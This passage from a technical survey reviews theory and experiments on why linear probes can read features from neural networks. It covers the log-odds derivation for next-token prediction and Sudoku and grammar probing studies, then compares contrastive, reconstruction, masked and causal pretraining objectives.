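Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that a token reveals its concepts. They write the probability of the next token y after a text x as a sum over all combinations c of concept values:

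p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

Setting this equal to the softmax formula and taking log-odds against a reference token gives one equation per token. If the output vectors are varied enough, these equations determine h. Under further conditions, the solution is approximately

h ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry per combination, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The final state is then a linear function of the log-probabilities that the text implies for the concepts, and for a concept with two values, a probe needs only a difference between such log-probabilities.

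The further conditions are demanding. The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, and the tokens in the derivation must imply nearly the same probabilities for them. But if tokens barely differ in what they reveal about the concepts, representing those concepts does little to help the model choose among them when predicting. Twenty two-valued concepts also have more than a million combinations, while a hidden state usually has a few thousand numbers, so the matrix A must compress the list heavily. A concept stays linearly readable only if the compression preserves it.

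Liu and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, using word pairs for 27 concepts. Each concept's probe weights aligned with the difference between the hidden states of that concept's paired words, and much less with the differences for other concepts. This is a weak test of the theory because they fitted the probes to the same pairs they used to compute the differences.

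### The part played by the output layer

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trace linear structure to the architecture. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, and the output vectors form another. If such a map can recover a feature from the hidden state in every context, the relevant information must lie in a subspace that does not depend on the context. The theorem follows almost directly from assuming that the feature is linearly recoverable, so it cannot show which features are.

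They trained a two-layer Transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%, compared with roughly 1% for guessing. With other random starting points, the model sometimes arranged the numbers in a circle, a known solution to this kind of task, and the linear probe then succeeded.

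Saurez and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to the one from gradient descent, but the two overlap because Jiang and colleagues also assume logits that are linear in the hidden state. The experiment suggests that this assumption matters, since learning to predict the right answer did not by itself make that answer linearly readable. Two models that learn the same task can therefore give different probe results if only one of them has a linear output layer, so a comparison of pretraining objectives needs to account for the output layer as well as the prediction task.

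### Masked prediction on a known grammar

Sentence structure is harder for the theory to explain, because a parse tree is not a choice between two tokens. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, trained masked models similar to RoBERTa on artificial text from a probabilistic grammar. The grammar's rules, each with a known probability, split a sentence into phrases, such as a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and split those further until only words remain. The researchers estimated the rules from English, but the text has no meaning, so a probe cannot infer its structure from what the words are about.

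When the grammar is known, the Inside-Outside algorithm can calculate the best possible prediction for a hidden word. For every stretch of neighbouring words and every category, it computes an inside probability, which is the chance that the category produces those words, and an outside probability, which is the chance of the rest of the sentence around them. The outside probabilities at the hidden word's position show which categories fit there. Combining them with the chance that each category produces each word gives the prediction. Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text generated by the grammar.

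The proof does not show that a trained model runs the algorithm, because another method could produce the same predictions. An exact version would need about 1,600 attention heads per layer for the English grammar, while BERT has 12. An approximate version with 15 heads still recovered parse trees from real English sentences with an F1 score of 71% (F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases that the parser finds).

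Zhao and colleagues then probed the trained models. On the artificial text, linear probes on the best layer of a 12-layer model recovered trees with an F1 score of 71%, compared with 82% for the exact algorithm and under 41% for probes on the model's input vectors. A second set of probes on the last layer predicted the algorithm's probability that a stretch of words forms a phrase. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values on English sentences.

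| Length of the stretch | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 words | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 4 words | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 5 words | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 words | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The gap between the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer grows with phrase length, so the model seems to store information about long phrases in a form that is only partly linear. This is consistent with the log-odds derivation, which covers the final choice between words but does not determine the form of the quantities that lead to it. The probe with a hidden layer may also do some of the computation itself. In a related control experiment on tree structure that used random labels, it learned the labels more easily than the linear probe did.

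With that control, the selectivity of linear probes (their accuracy on the real labels minus their accuracy on random ones) rose from −15 percentage points at the input to 21 at layer 9, and was 19 at the last layer. Masked prediction therefore made structure easier for linear probes to read, mostly in layers where the softmax derivation does not guarantee this.

Zhao and colleagues leave causal models to future work. A causal model could predict optimally while weighing only the structures that fit the words so far.

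### Sudoku and the last layer

Sudoku offers a similar test for causal models, because the rules determine every useful quantity. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer causal Transformer on the steps of a Sudoku solver. Each token places one digit in one cell, and the model solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They trained linear probes on the model's state at the end of the clues, before its first move.

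Probes for whether a row, column or box already contains a digit were perfect from the middle layers through the last. Probes for a cell's candidates (the digits that could still legally go there) were perfect in layers 4 to 6 but much worse at layer 8. Probes for the digit in a filled cell levelled off at about 80% accuracy.

The rules explain much of the difference. A digit is a candidate in an empty cell if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. A linear probe can compute this by adding three yes-or-no features, for whether the digit is in the row, the column and the box, and checking that the total is zero. But a digit present in all three need not be in that cell, so the same features don't determine the contents of a filled cell. The researchers also changed these features for a cell as if the digit were already there. At layer 4, this changed the model's preferred move in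 more than 99% of cases, so the model uses these features.

The log-odds derivation helps explain the drop at the last layer. The output layer has to rank the possible next moves, and the solver prioritizes moves that the rules force. A legal digit in an undecided cell is often as unlikely to come next as an illegal one, so distinguishing them at the last layer does little to reduce the loss. Earlier layers still need the candidate digits to compute which moves are forced.

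Kniazev and Fijalkow also found 91 neurons in the last layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one candidate left. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in that cell by about 3. This keeps the log-odds within the cell unchanged, where the correct digit usually leads already, and makes the model choose this cell over others. Because the boost also raises the logits of the eight illegal digits, it could make it harder for a single linear boundary to separate legal digits from illegal ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test whether this causes the drop.

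A different output format can preserve the candidates. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) recovered a Sudoku model's candidate digits for a cell with high accuracy directly from its logits, without training a probe. The model learned to predict the cell's value, so the possible digits are alternative answers to the same prediction. How the training data divide a problem into tokens can therefore affect what remains readable at the last layer, even when the objective is the same.

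### Middle layers and unused information

Most of these theorems concern only the state just before the softmax. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend the comparison of equivalent models to middle layers, for both next-token predictors and masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an input. If two training runs produce the same outputs, their middle-layer states match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

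√(2L + L²)

Here 1 + L limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink distances between states. With no distortion, L is 0 and the match is exact. Allowing 10% distortion gives an L of 0.1 and a factor of 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The condition is hard to test in a large model, and it fits poorly where later layers discard information. For example, if two Sudoku boards have different candidates but the same likely next moves, the later layers have to bring clearly different states close together.

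Even an exact match would show only that two runs organise their middle layers in the same way, not that a given property is linear in either run. The softmax derivation does not show this either, because many non-linear steps may separate a middle layer from the output.

The theorems are least informative about properties that aren't needed to predict any token. A linear probe may still be able to read such a property, because the network may carry it over from the input or compute it as a step towards something else. But the property may also be missing, or present only in a non-linear form, without increasing the loss. The truth of a statement can be such a property, since it often doesn't affect the next word.

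## Theory: contrastive learning against reconstruction

The log-odds argument relies on a fixed output vector for each token in a vocabulary, so it doesn't cover contrastive learning or pixel reconstruction, which have no vocabulary. But their losses also have known optima, and in simplified models researchers can calculate which properties of the input each objective preserves.

### The optimum of each loss

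The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). An encoder f turns each view of an input into a vector. For a view x, the batch contains one matching view x⁺, which comes from the same original, and many views of other originals. In its usual form, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / Σ exp(f(x)·f(x′)) ]

where the sum runs over all the candidates x′. This is the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick out the matching view. At the optimum,

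f(x)·f(x′) = log [ p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′)) ] + constant

Here p(x, x′) is the probability of drawing the two views as a matching pair, and p(x) p(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently. Two views that occur together 20 times as often as chance predicts score log 20, or about 3, higher than two that occur together only as often as chance predicts. The number of other views in the batch doesn't change this optimum. The constant can take any value because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE therefore learns the probability ratio only up to a constant factor.

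A denoising network g receives a noisy copy x̃ of a clean input x and minimises the average squared distance between its output g(x̃) and x. The best possible output is the conditional mean E[x | x̃], the average of all clean inputs that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability given x̃. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives this for several distributions. If a hidden pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting either colour gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting grey (0.5) gives 0.25, so the optimal network outputs grey.

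*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) described the optimal reconstruction as a weighted average of nearby data points. *Geometric Regularity in Deterministic Sampling Dynamics of Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2025) shows that, for a finite training set and Gaussian noise, the optimal reconstruction is a weighted average of the training examples, with weights that depend on each example's distance from the noisy input.

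The contrastive optimum directly constrains the encoder's vectors, which a researcher would probe. The denoising optimum constrains only the output, so the network's hidden states can take any form from which the remaining layers can compute the conditional mean.

### Guarantees for linear classification

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave an early guarantee for linear classifiers in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. They assumed that the data come from hidden classes, such as "dog", and that the two matching inputs are drawn independently from one class. The other inputs come from all classes in their natural proportions. The later classification task must use the same hidden classes.

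The proof uses a linear classifier that compares f(x) with the average vector of each class. The contrastive loss, with one negative example, compares f(x) with a random member of its own class and a random input from the whole population. Because the loss is convex, replacing random members with class averages can only lower it. Let τ be the chance that two random draws come from the same class. Then

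classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − τ) / (1 − τ)

plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.2 guarantees a classification loss of at most about 0.11.

The τ appears because negative sampling sometimes draws the supposedly different input from the same class. These collisions contribute a loss of at least 1 on average, so the contrastive loss can't fall below τ, and it gets close only if the vectors within each class vary little. The guarantee is an average over pairs of classes, so the result for a particular pair can be much worse. Arora and colleagues also construct a case in which training produces a representation far from the best one available.

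The independence assumption fits image training badly. Two crops of one dog photograph share lighting, background and coat colour, far more than the label "dog" implies. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces independence with an assumption about how views connect. Its augmentation graph has a node for every possible view. The weight of the edge between two views is the probability that random augmentation (cropping, blurring or recolouring) produces both from one original. Two very different photographs of French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate photographs can still connect them.

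They also use a slightly different loss:

loss = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

where x⁻ is an independently drawn view. With enough dimensions, the minimum is at f(x)·f(x′) = p(x, x′) / (p(x) p(x′)), the same ratio as in InfoNCE but without the logarithm. Suppose there are two equally common classes and matching views share nothing except their class. The ratio is then 2 for views of the same class and 0 for views of different classes. An encoder can reproduce these values by giving every view of one class the vector (√2, 0) and every view of the other (0, √2), and a linear probe separates them perfectly.

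In realistic graphs, the classes are neither fully separate nor uniform inside. For an encoder that outputs k numbers, HaoChen and colleagues prove that the error of the best linear probe is at most about

α / ρ²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only one augmented view. To define ρ, divide the graph into k/2 groups and calculate what share of each group's edge weight leads out of the group. The largest of these shares, in the division that keeps it as small as possible, is ρ. It is large when any division into that many groups has to cut through well-connected views. The theorem also requires k to be at least twice the number of classes, and the network to be able to represent an optimal solution.

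Augmentation affects both quantities. Mild augmentation leaves photographs of one class poorly connected, which lowers ρ. Very small crops can raise α, because a patch of grass could come from a photograph of a dog or a horse. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, reach a similar conclusion, using the example of tyre crops that connect different cars. They also construct a case in which matching views have identical vectors and the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, yet classification is no better than guessing. This can happen when the augmentation changes nothing. The two views of a photograph are then identical, so any encoder gives them the same vector, and the vectors can be evenly spread with the classes mixed at random.

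The architecture also matters. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, found that networks trained with the same augmentations and contrastive loss could perform very differently on later tasks, for both images and text. They also proved that guarantees based only on the augmentations and the loss can be vacuous. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), the contrastive loss doesn't determine the geometry of the underlying variables when the training pairs aren't diverse enough, and only constraints on the network, not more data, can make up for this.

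Reconstruction has guarantees of its own. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, study tasks such as predicting a missing image patch. The simplest case assumes that the visible part A and the hidden part B are independent given the label y. The best prediction of B is then

E[B | A] = Σ p(y | A) E[B | y]

which is a linear function of the label probabilities. With two labels, a linear probe on this prediction can recover p(y | A) as long as the average hidden part differs between the labels. Lee and colleagues extend the argument to approximate independence, given the label and other hidden variables.

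Light noise violates this assumption because a noisy copy shares nearly everything with its clean original. HaoChen and colleagues likewise object that predicting one view from another doesn't yield a good representation when the two are very similar. Hiding a large patch should come closer to satisfying the assumption, although neighbouring patches still share colours and textures.

### A closed-form comparison

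The guarantees depend on different assumptions, so they don't show which objective is better for a given property. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two directly by solving both problems exactly for linear encoders with the same augmentations.

Van Assel and colleagues' solution covers joint-embedding methods in general. These methods train an encoder to give matching vectors to two views of the same input, so they need some way to stop it from giving every input the same vector. Contrastive methods push the vectors of other inputs away, while non-contrastive methods train only on matching pairs and use other safeguards (*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, 2025). Van Assel and colleagues require the encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated and to have a variance of 1, which they argue stands in for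 the safeguards of most popular methods.

Consider a single direction in the input, such as overall brightness. Let c be its variance across the data and a the variance of the independent noise that augmentation adds to it. If the encoder discards this direction, the decoder can only output its average, and the squared error is c. If the encoder keeps it, the best linear decoder multiplies the noisy value by c/(c + a), which leaves an error of ca/(c + a). Keeping the direction therefore reduces the error by

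c − ca/(c + a) = c²/(c + a)

Joint embedding compares two noisy copies instead. They share a variance of c and each has a total variance of c + a, so the correlation between them is

c/(c + a)

When the outputs have variance 1, the average squared distance between the two views is 2 × (1 − correlation), so the directions with the highest correlation give the smallest distance. If the representation can keep only k directions, reconstruction keeps those with the largest c²/(c + a), and joint embedding keeps those with the largest c/(c + a). These formulas apply when the data and the augmentation vary independently along the same set of directions. The general theorems first find the directions using matrix decompositions.

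The extra factor of c makes reconstruction sensitive to scale. Multiplying both the signal and the noise in a direction by 10 makes its reconstruction score 100 times larger but doesn't change its correlation.

Suppose an encoder can keep only one of the input's two directions, the signal or the nuisance. The sign of the signal is the label, and the nuisance is unrelated to the label. The signal has c = 1 and a = 0.25, so it scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 under both methods. The table gives the nuisance's score for different variances. Each method keeps the nuisance instead of the signal when the nuisance scores above 0.8 under that method.

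| Nuisance variance c | Augmentation variance a | Reconstruction score | Reconstruction keeps | Joint-embedding score | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | nuisance | 1 | nuisance |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | nuisance | 0.5 | signal |
| 4 | 20 | 0.67 | signal | 0.17 | signal |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | signal | 1 | nuisance |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.18 | signal | 0.71 | signal |

For the strong nuisance (c = 4), joint embedding keeps the signal when 4/(4 + a) is below 0.8, or a > 1. Reconstruction keeps it only when 16/(4 + a) is below 0.8, or a > 16. At a = 4, a linear probe can therefore predict the label perfectly from the joint-embedding code of a clean input, but performs at chance on the reconstruction code.

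For the weak nuisance (c = 0.25), reconstruction keeps the signal even if augmentation doesn't change the nuisance. Joint embedding then keeps the nuisance, because it is identical in both views and so has a correlation of 1 between them, however little it varies. Joint embedding switches to the signal once a exceeds 0.0625. With a single signal direction, joint embedding needs less augmentation than reconstruction if the nuisance has more variance than the signal, more if it has less, and the same amount if the variances are equal.

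More unlabelled data doesn't remove these thresholds, because without labels only the augmentation can indicate that the nuisance is irrelevant. In the same linear setting, Van Assel and colleagues prove that supervised training with enough labelled data ignores the nuisance whatever the augmentation, since the labels supply that information.

Whether a feature is a nuisance also depends on the probe. Random colour changes during training help a joint-embedding model recognise objects under different lighting, but they also reward the model for discarding colour. A probe for colour may therefore do worse on this model than on a reconstruction model.

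### Tests on corrupted data

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the linear solutions on handwritten digits. They reduced the images to 50 components and added 50 components of pure noise. Reconstruction filtered out weak noise with every augmentation they tried, but it failed to filter out strong noise, even with more data and augmentation that closely resembled the noise. Joint embedding always needed some augmentation that resembled the noise, but the noise's strength made little difference. They found similar patterns in single-cell gene activity data. Since they used their own exact solutions, these tests mainly show that the thresholds matter at the variances of real data.

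Testing deep networks is more informative, because the theory doesn't cover them. The researchers corrupted ImageNet photographs at several severity levels and trained linear probes on the frozen networks. The masked autoencoder MAE reconstructs hidden patches, while DINO and BYOL are non-contrastive joint-embedding methods. The table gives percent probe accuracy at the lowest and highest severity.

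| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

MAE lost about twice as much accuracy as DINO and BYOL, which fits the prediction for strong nuisances. The comparison with DINO is fairer, since both used the same vision Transformer, while BYOL used a ResNet. But each method had its own default augmentations, so the objective wasn't the only difference. Pixelation and blur also destroy useful detail, which violates the theory's assumption that corruption leaves the signal intact. Gaussian noise comes closest to meeting that assumption, and the gap is large there too.

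A further experiment tested the claim about augmentation by corrupting the small images of CIFAR-10 and then adding the same kind of corruption to the augmentations. The added augmentation improved probe accuracy for the contrastive method SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption type and strength. With fairly strong artificial fog, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 67.1%. On a smaller set of combinations, the non-contrastive method VICReg improved in 85% of cases and BYOL, also non-contrastive, in 60%. These results support the idea that augmentation should resemble the nuisance, but the experiment included no reconstruction method, so it can't test whether reconstruction needs more of this augmentation.

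### Reconstruction and high-variance detail

Natural images seem to be a case of strong nuisances. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split the pixel data of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, by how much variance each direction explains. They then trained image classifiers on parts of the data. A classifier trained on the top directions, which explain 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on the bottom directions, which explain only 20%, reached 55%. Without noise, c²/(c + a) reduces to c, so a narrow linear autoencoder keeps exactly the top directions. (This is principal component analysis, or PCA.)

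The mismatch between the directions that helped reconstruction and those that helped classification grew with busier backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution. On images without backgrounds, the two sets largely coincided. Deep autoencoders also learned the high-variance directions first and the useful low-variance ones much later, which may explain why masked autoencoders benefit from very long training.

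A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, one with reconstruction alone and one with an added classification loss. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A network can include or omit the features that separate the classes with almost no effect on the pixel error.

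They also prove that adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction doesn't help a linear autoencoder. When a is the same in every direction, the autoencoder's score c²/(c + a) still increases with c, so the order of the directions doesn't change. The joint-embedding score c/(c + a) also increases with c, so both methods keep the highest-variance directions. Joint embedding has an advantage only if the augmentation disturbs the nuisance more than the signal.

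Masking can change the order, but whether it helps depends on the data. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, it helped on CIFAR-100, where reconstruction and classification were poorly aligned. On handwritten Arabic digits, where they were already well aligned, masking patches larger than one pixel did harm.

Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, explain one way masking helps. Their loss measures error only on the hidden values, so the model can't use a value to predict itself. Suppose two pixels each equal a shared signal of variance 1 plus independent noise of variance 0.5, and a third pixel is pure noise of variance 10. Ordinary reconstruction limited to one direction keeps the third pixel, because its variance of 10 exceeds the variance of 2.5 along the direction that combines the other two. In masked prediction, the third pixel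 neither helps predict the others nor can be predicted from them, so only the shared signal reduces the error.

For data with one shared feature and noise of unequal strength, they prove that masked prediction partly recovers the feature when the number of samples is proportional to the number of input values. Under additional conditions on the noise, PCA fails at any fixed ratio of samples to input values. Van Assel and colleagues' formula instead assumes that the network reconstructs the whole input, so it may exaggerate the disadvantage of masked autoencoders.

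### Wide networks and discrete tokens

The worked example depends on the encoder being able to keep only one direction. If it could keep two, both methods would keep the signal and the nuisance, and a linear probe could read the label from either code. Balestriero and LeCun make the same point about large autoencoders, which can eventually learn useful features along with everything else. They add that the capacity required grows with image resolution and background complexity.

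*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) gives a small example with 20 noisy measurements of a hidden system. A joint-embedding model that compressed the measurements to four numbers did considerably better than a model trained to reconstruct them. But when the noise was strong, the fifth to eighth principal components did better still. PCA had separated the signal from the noise but put the noise in the first four components, so a code of eight numbers would have contained both. Hidden states in deep networks usually have far more dimensions, so they are less likely to lose the signal completely.

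A linear probe can read any direction that a linear encoder keeps. But a deep network can keep a property without making it linearly readable, as the Othello model did with the colours of the discs. The closed-form results don't cover this case.

Text also differs because masked and causal language models predict discrete tokens. The loss on a pixel grows with the distance between the predicted and true values, but there is no such distance between tokens. If a hidden word is equally likely to be "Tuesday" or "Thursday", the optimal prediction gives each a probability of 0.5, whereas the optimal pixel denoiser would output a blend of two equally likely images. In text, the closest counterpart to high-variance detail is probably whatever helps predict many tokens, such as spelling and set phrases.

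Discrete targets don't necessarily lead to more abstract features. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) notes that image models trained to predict pixels or learned patch tokens typically learn less abstract features than joint-embedding models. It isn't clear how far this applies to text, where the tokens are words and word pieces that already have meanings.

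The reasoning about augmentation applies more easily to contrastive text models. If the two views of a sentence were made by deleting random words, one view would sometimes lose the word "not". Training would then pull together the vectors of a statement and its negation, which would make it harder for a linear probe to tell whether the statement is true. The dropout in SimCSE leaves the words intact, so it avoids this problem.

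## Controlled experiments on masked and causal text models

A causal model uses its last hidden state at each position to predict the next token, while a masked model uses it to predict the token at that position. If training adapts the earlier layers to these targets, the models should also differ in what they retain about each word from layer to layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested this by training one architecture on the same text with different objectives.

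### What each objective does to a word

The experiment used a six-layer Transformer with 512-dimensional hidden states and three objectives: causal language modelling, masked language modelling and translation from English. The three models started from the same weights and were trained on the same English sentences (5.8 million in the main version). The masked model trained for a million steps and the others until they converged, so the match wasn't perfect. The findings held for other starting weights, for both German and French as target languages, and for datasets of 2.5 to 38 million sentences.

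A translation model has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which uses the encoder's states to generate the translation. Voita and colleagues examined only the encoder, whose states don't predict any token directly.

The mutual information between a token and a vector of 512 numbers is hard to calculate, so the researchers took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted their hidden states at each layer into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. They then calculated how much information the cluster gives about the token. If the 1,000 tokens were equally common, identifying one would take log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Clusters that each contained a single token would give all 10 bits. Clusters that each mixed four tokens in equal shares, such as "is", "are", "was" and "were", would give only about 8, because telling the four apart takes another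 2.

In the causal model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. The translation encoder lost much less information about the current token, presumably because the decoder needs that information to translate the word. In the masked model, information about the current token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

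The recovery is possible because a single token's state can regain information from its neighbours, even though a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Training also encourages the masked model to restore visible words, because some target words are left unchanged and the model must be able to output them. When the researchers replaced words at random instead, information about the replacement faded through the layers and information about the original word grew. By the same reasoning, diffusion language models should show a late recovery, since they also predict hidden tokens at their own positions.

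A second method gave similar results. For each of 100 words, the researchers mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words and checked how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. They also used nearest neighbours to track other properties. A word's position in the sentence faded in the causal and masked models but remained visible in the translation encoder. In the masked model, the identity of adjacent words mattered most at the second layer and less after that.

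In the causal model, information about grammar changed across layers in the same way as information about word identity. The researchers used supertags, labels that describe how a word combines with the phrases to its left and right. The part of the tag about the left became more prominent in the lower layers and then faded, while the part about the right emerged.

Changing the objective altered the hidden states far more than a new random initialization did. The masked model's states were closer to the translation encoder's than to the causal model's. Voita and colleagues suggest this may be because the masked model and the translation encoder both read the whole sentence, or because both have to preserve information about the current word. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the causal model differs in both respects. They also suggest that these patterns explain why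 masked pretraining transferred better to other tasks at the time. The top layer of a causal model has lost information about the current word and has no access to the words that follow.

These estimates of information can overstate or understate what a linear probe can read. In the earlier two-number example, four clusters would perfectly capture a property that no linear probe can detect. A hidden state may also store a word's identity in a direction with little variance. The clusters would then mostly reflect other, larger differences, but a linear probe could still read the word. The falling curve for the causal model is therefore only indirect evidence about what a linear probe would find.

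### Similar best scores, different layers

Alajrami and Aletras seem to contradict the 2019 results, since most of their probe scores differed little between five versions of BERT pretrained with different objectives. Two of the objectives, masked language modelling and detecting shuffled or replaced words, were linguistically motivated. The other three were predicting a hidden word's first character, the sum of its character codes modulo 5, and a random label from 0 to 4.

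The differences between the models' best layers are small, but the layer-by-layer results contain much larger ones. The table gives the 12-layer models' percent accuracy on two tests: predicting a sentence's length and detecting whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. Guessing gives 50% on the second test.

| Objective | Length, best layer | Length, last layer | Swapped words, layer 6 | Swapped words, best layer |
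|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked language modelling | 96.0 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 86.5 |
| Detecting shuffled or replaced words | 92.9 | 90.1 | 83.3 | 91.3 |
| First character | 93.7 | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Character codes | 92.9 | 86.4 | 69.6 | 82.7 |
| Random labels | 95.0 | 93.6 | 50.0 | 68.9 |

The models' best layers predict sentence length about equally well, but their last-layer scores differ by up to 20 points. The model trained on random labels scores highest at that layer, and the masked model scores lowest. An untrained BERT in an earlier study scored 92.5%, so sentence length is easy to read before any training, and masked language modelling makes it harder to read in the upper layers. This fits the 2019 finding that information about position fades in masked models. When a network learns little from its objective, training is also unlikely to remove such information.

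When probed for swapped words, the first-character model's best score is within two points of the masked model's, but a probe on its sixth layer does no better than guessing. An objective can move a property to other layers, or preserve it through more of them, with little effect on the best score. This is the main reason both studies can be right, since one compared the models layer by layer and the other mainly compared their best layers.

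The objectives are also more similar than they look. The word determines its first character, so the best prediction for "c" is the total probability of all words that start with c, such as "cat" and "computer". Predicting the first character or the character codes therefore requires much of the same knowledge as predicting the word itself. None of the five objectives was causal, so the study didn't include the largest contrast from 2019. The probes also differed, because Alajrami and Aletras used non-linear ones on the special token that BERT places before each text, not on ordinary words.

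Pretraining on random labels should be the strictest test of whether the objective matters, but the results are hard to interpret. In the 12-layer model, probes for the tense of the main verb reached 72.1% accuracy, against 88.5% after masked language modelling. In an eight-layer model, random labels did slightly better than masked language modelling (86.1% against 85.9%). The learning rate for random labels was 20 times lower in the larger model, which may explain part of its poor result. Probes on the eight-layer random-label model also detected swapped words with 74.2% accuracy, and it isn't clear how a model could learn about word order from labels that can't be predicted from the text. Alajrami and Aletras speculate that models mainly learn which words occur together, whatever the objective.

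### Matched models after fine-tuning

Two larger comparisons from 2025 include causal models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, using the same English web texts in the same order for every model. They fine-tuned the whole network for each task before scoring it, and also gave the causal models two-way attention at that stage.

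At all three sizes, masked models did better at classifying texts and at answering questions about a passage. Causal models matched them at labelling individual tokens, such as the names of people and places, and clearly beat them at 610 million parameters. Causal models also learned faster, leading for the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps on classification and question answering, and for the first 20,000 on document retrieval. One likely reason is that a causal model learns from every token, while these masked models learned from only 40%.

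Causal models could still discard the current token despite the strong results on individual tokens, because fine-tuning can change the upper layers so that they preserve what the lower layers contain, and two-way attention lets them use later words. A fine-tuned score therefore doesn't show whether the token was readable in the original last layer.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained much longer in *Seq vs Seq*, on up to 2 trillion tokens. Their Ettin models come in pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an "encoder", here a masked model with two-way attention, and a "decoder", a causal model. The two have the same architecture, data and training recipe apart from the objective and attention pattern. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the 150-million-parameter encoder was 89.2% accurate and the 400-million-parameter decoder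 88.2%. Decoders did better on most text-generation tasks, for which the models were not fine-tuned.

They then trained each finished model on the reverse objective, for 50 billion tokens at most sizes. The converted decoders hardly improved on the sentence-pair task. They improved considerably at retrieval but still trailed the original encoders, scoring 41.4 against 42.2 at 400 million parameters. On generative tasks, converted encoders trailed the original decoders by a margin that grew with size, reaching more than 6 points at 1 billion parameters. At that size, the converted encoder still beat the decoder on a multiple-choice knowledge test (37.0 against 27.0), but it did much worse on mathematical word problems (18.9 against 32.0).

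Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found better results from switching a causal model to masked training. They trained pretrained causal and masked models for another 22,000 steps with the masked objective. The originally causal model then scored higher than the other on text classification and matched it on question answering and retrieval. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of pretraining, since causal models have their greatest advantage when data are scarce.

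The length of the second phase relative to the first may also matter. Those 22,000 steps covered about 52 billion tokens, roughly half as many as the original training. The second phase in the Ettin experiment covered 50 billion tokens, only 2.5% as many as Ettin's original training. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues varied the length of the second phase, the converted causal model roughly matched the masked one on text classification after 12,000 steps and was clearly ahead after 22,000. Weller and colleagues reported only one length for each model size, so it is unclear whether a longer second phase would have closed the gap in the Ettin experiment.

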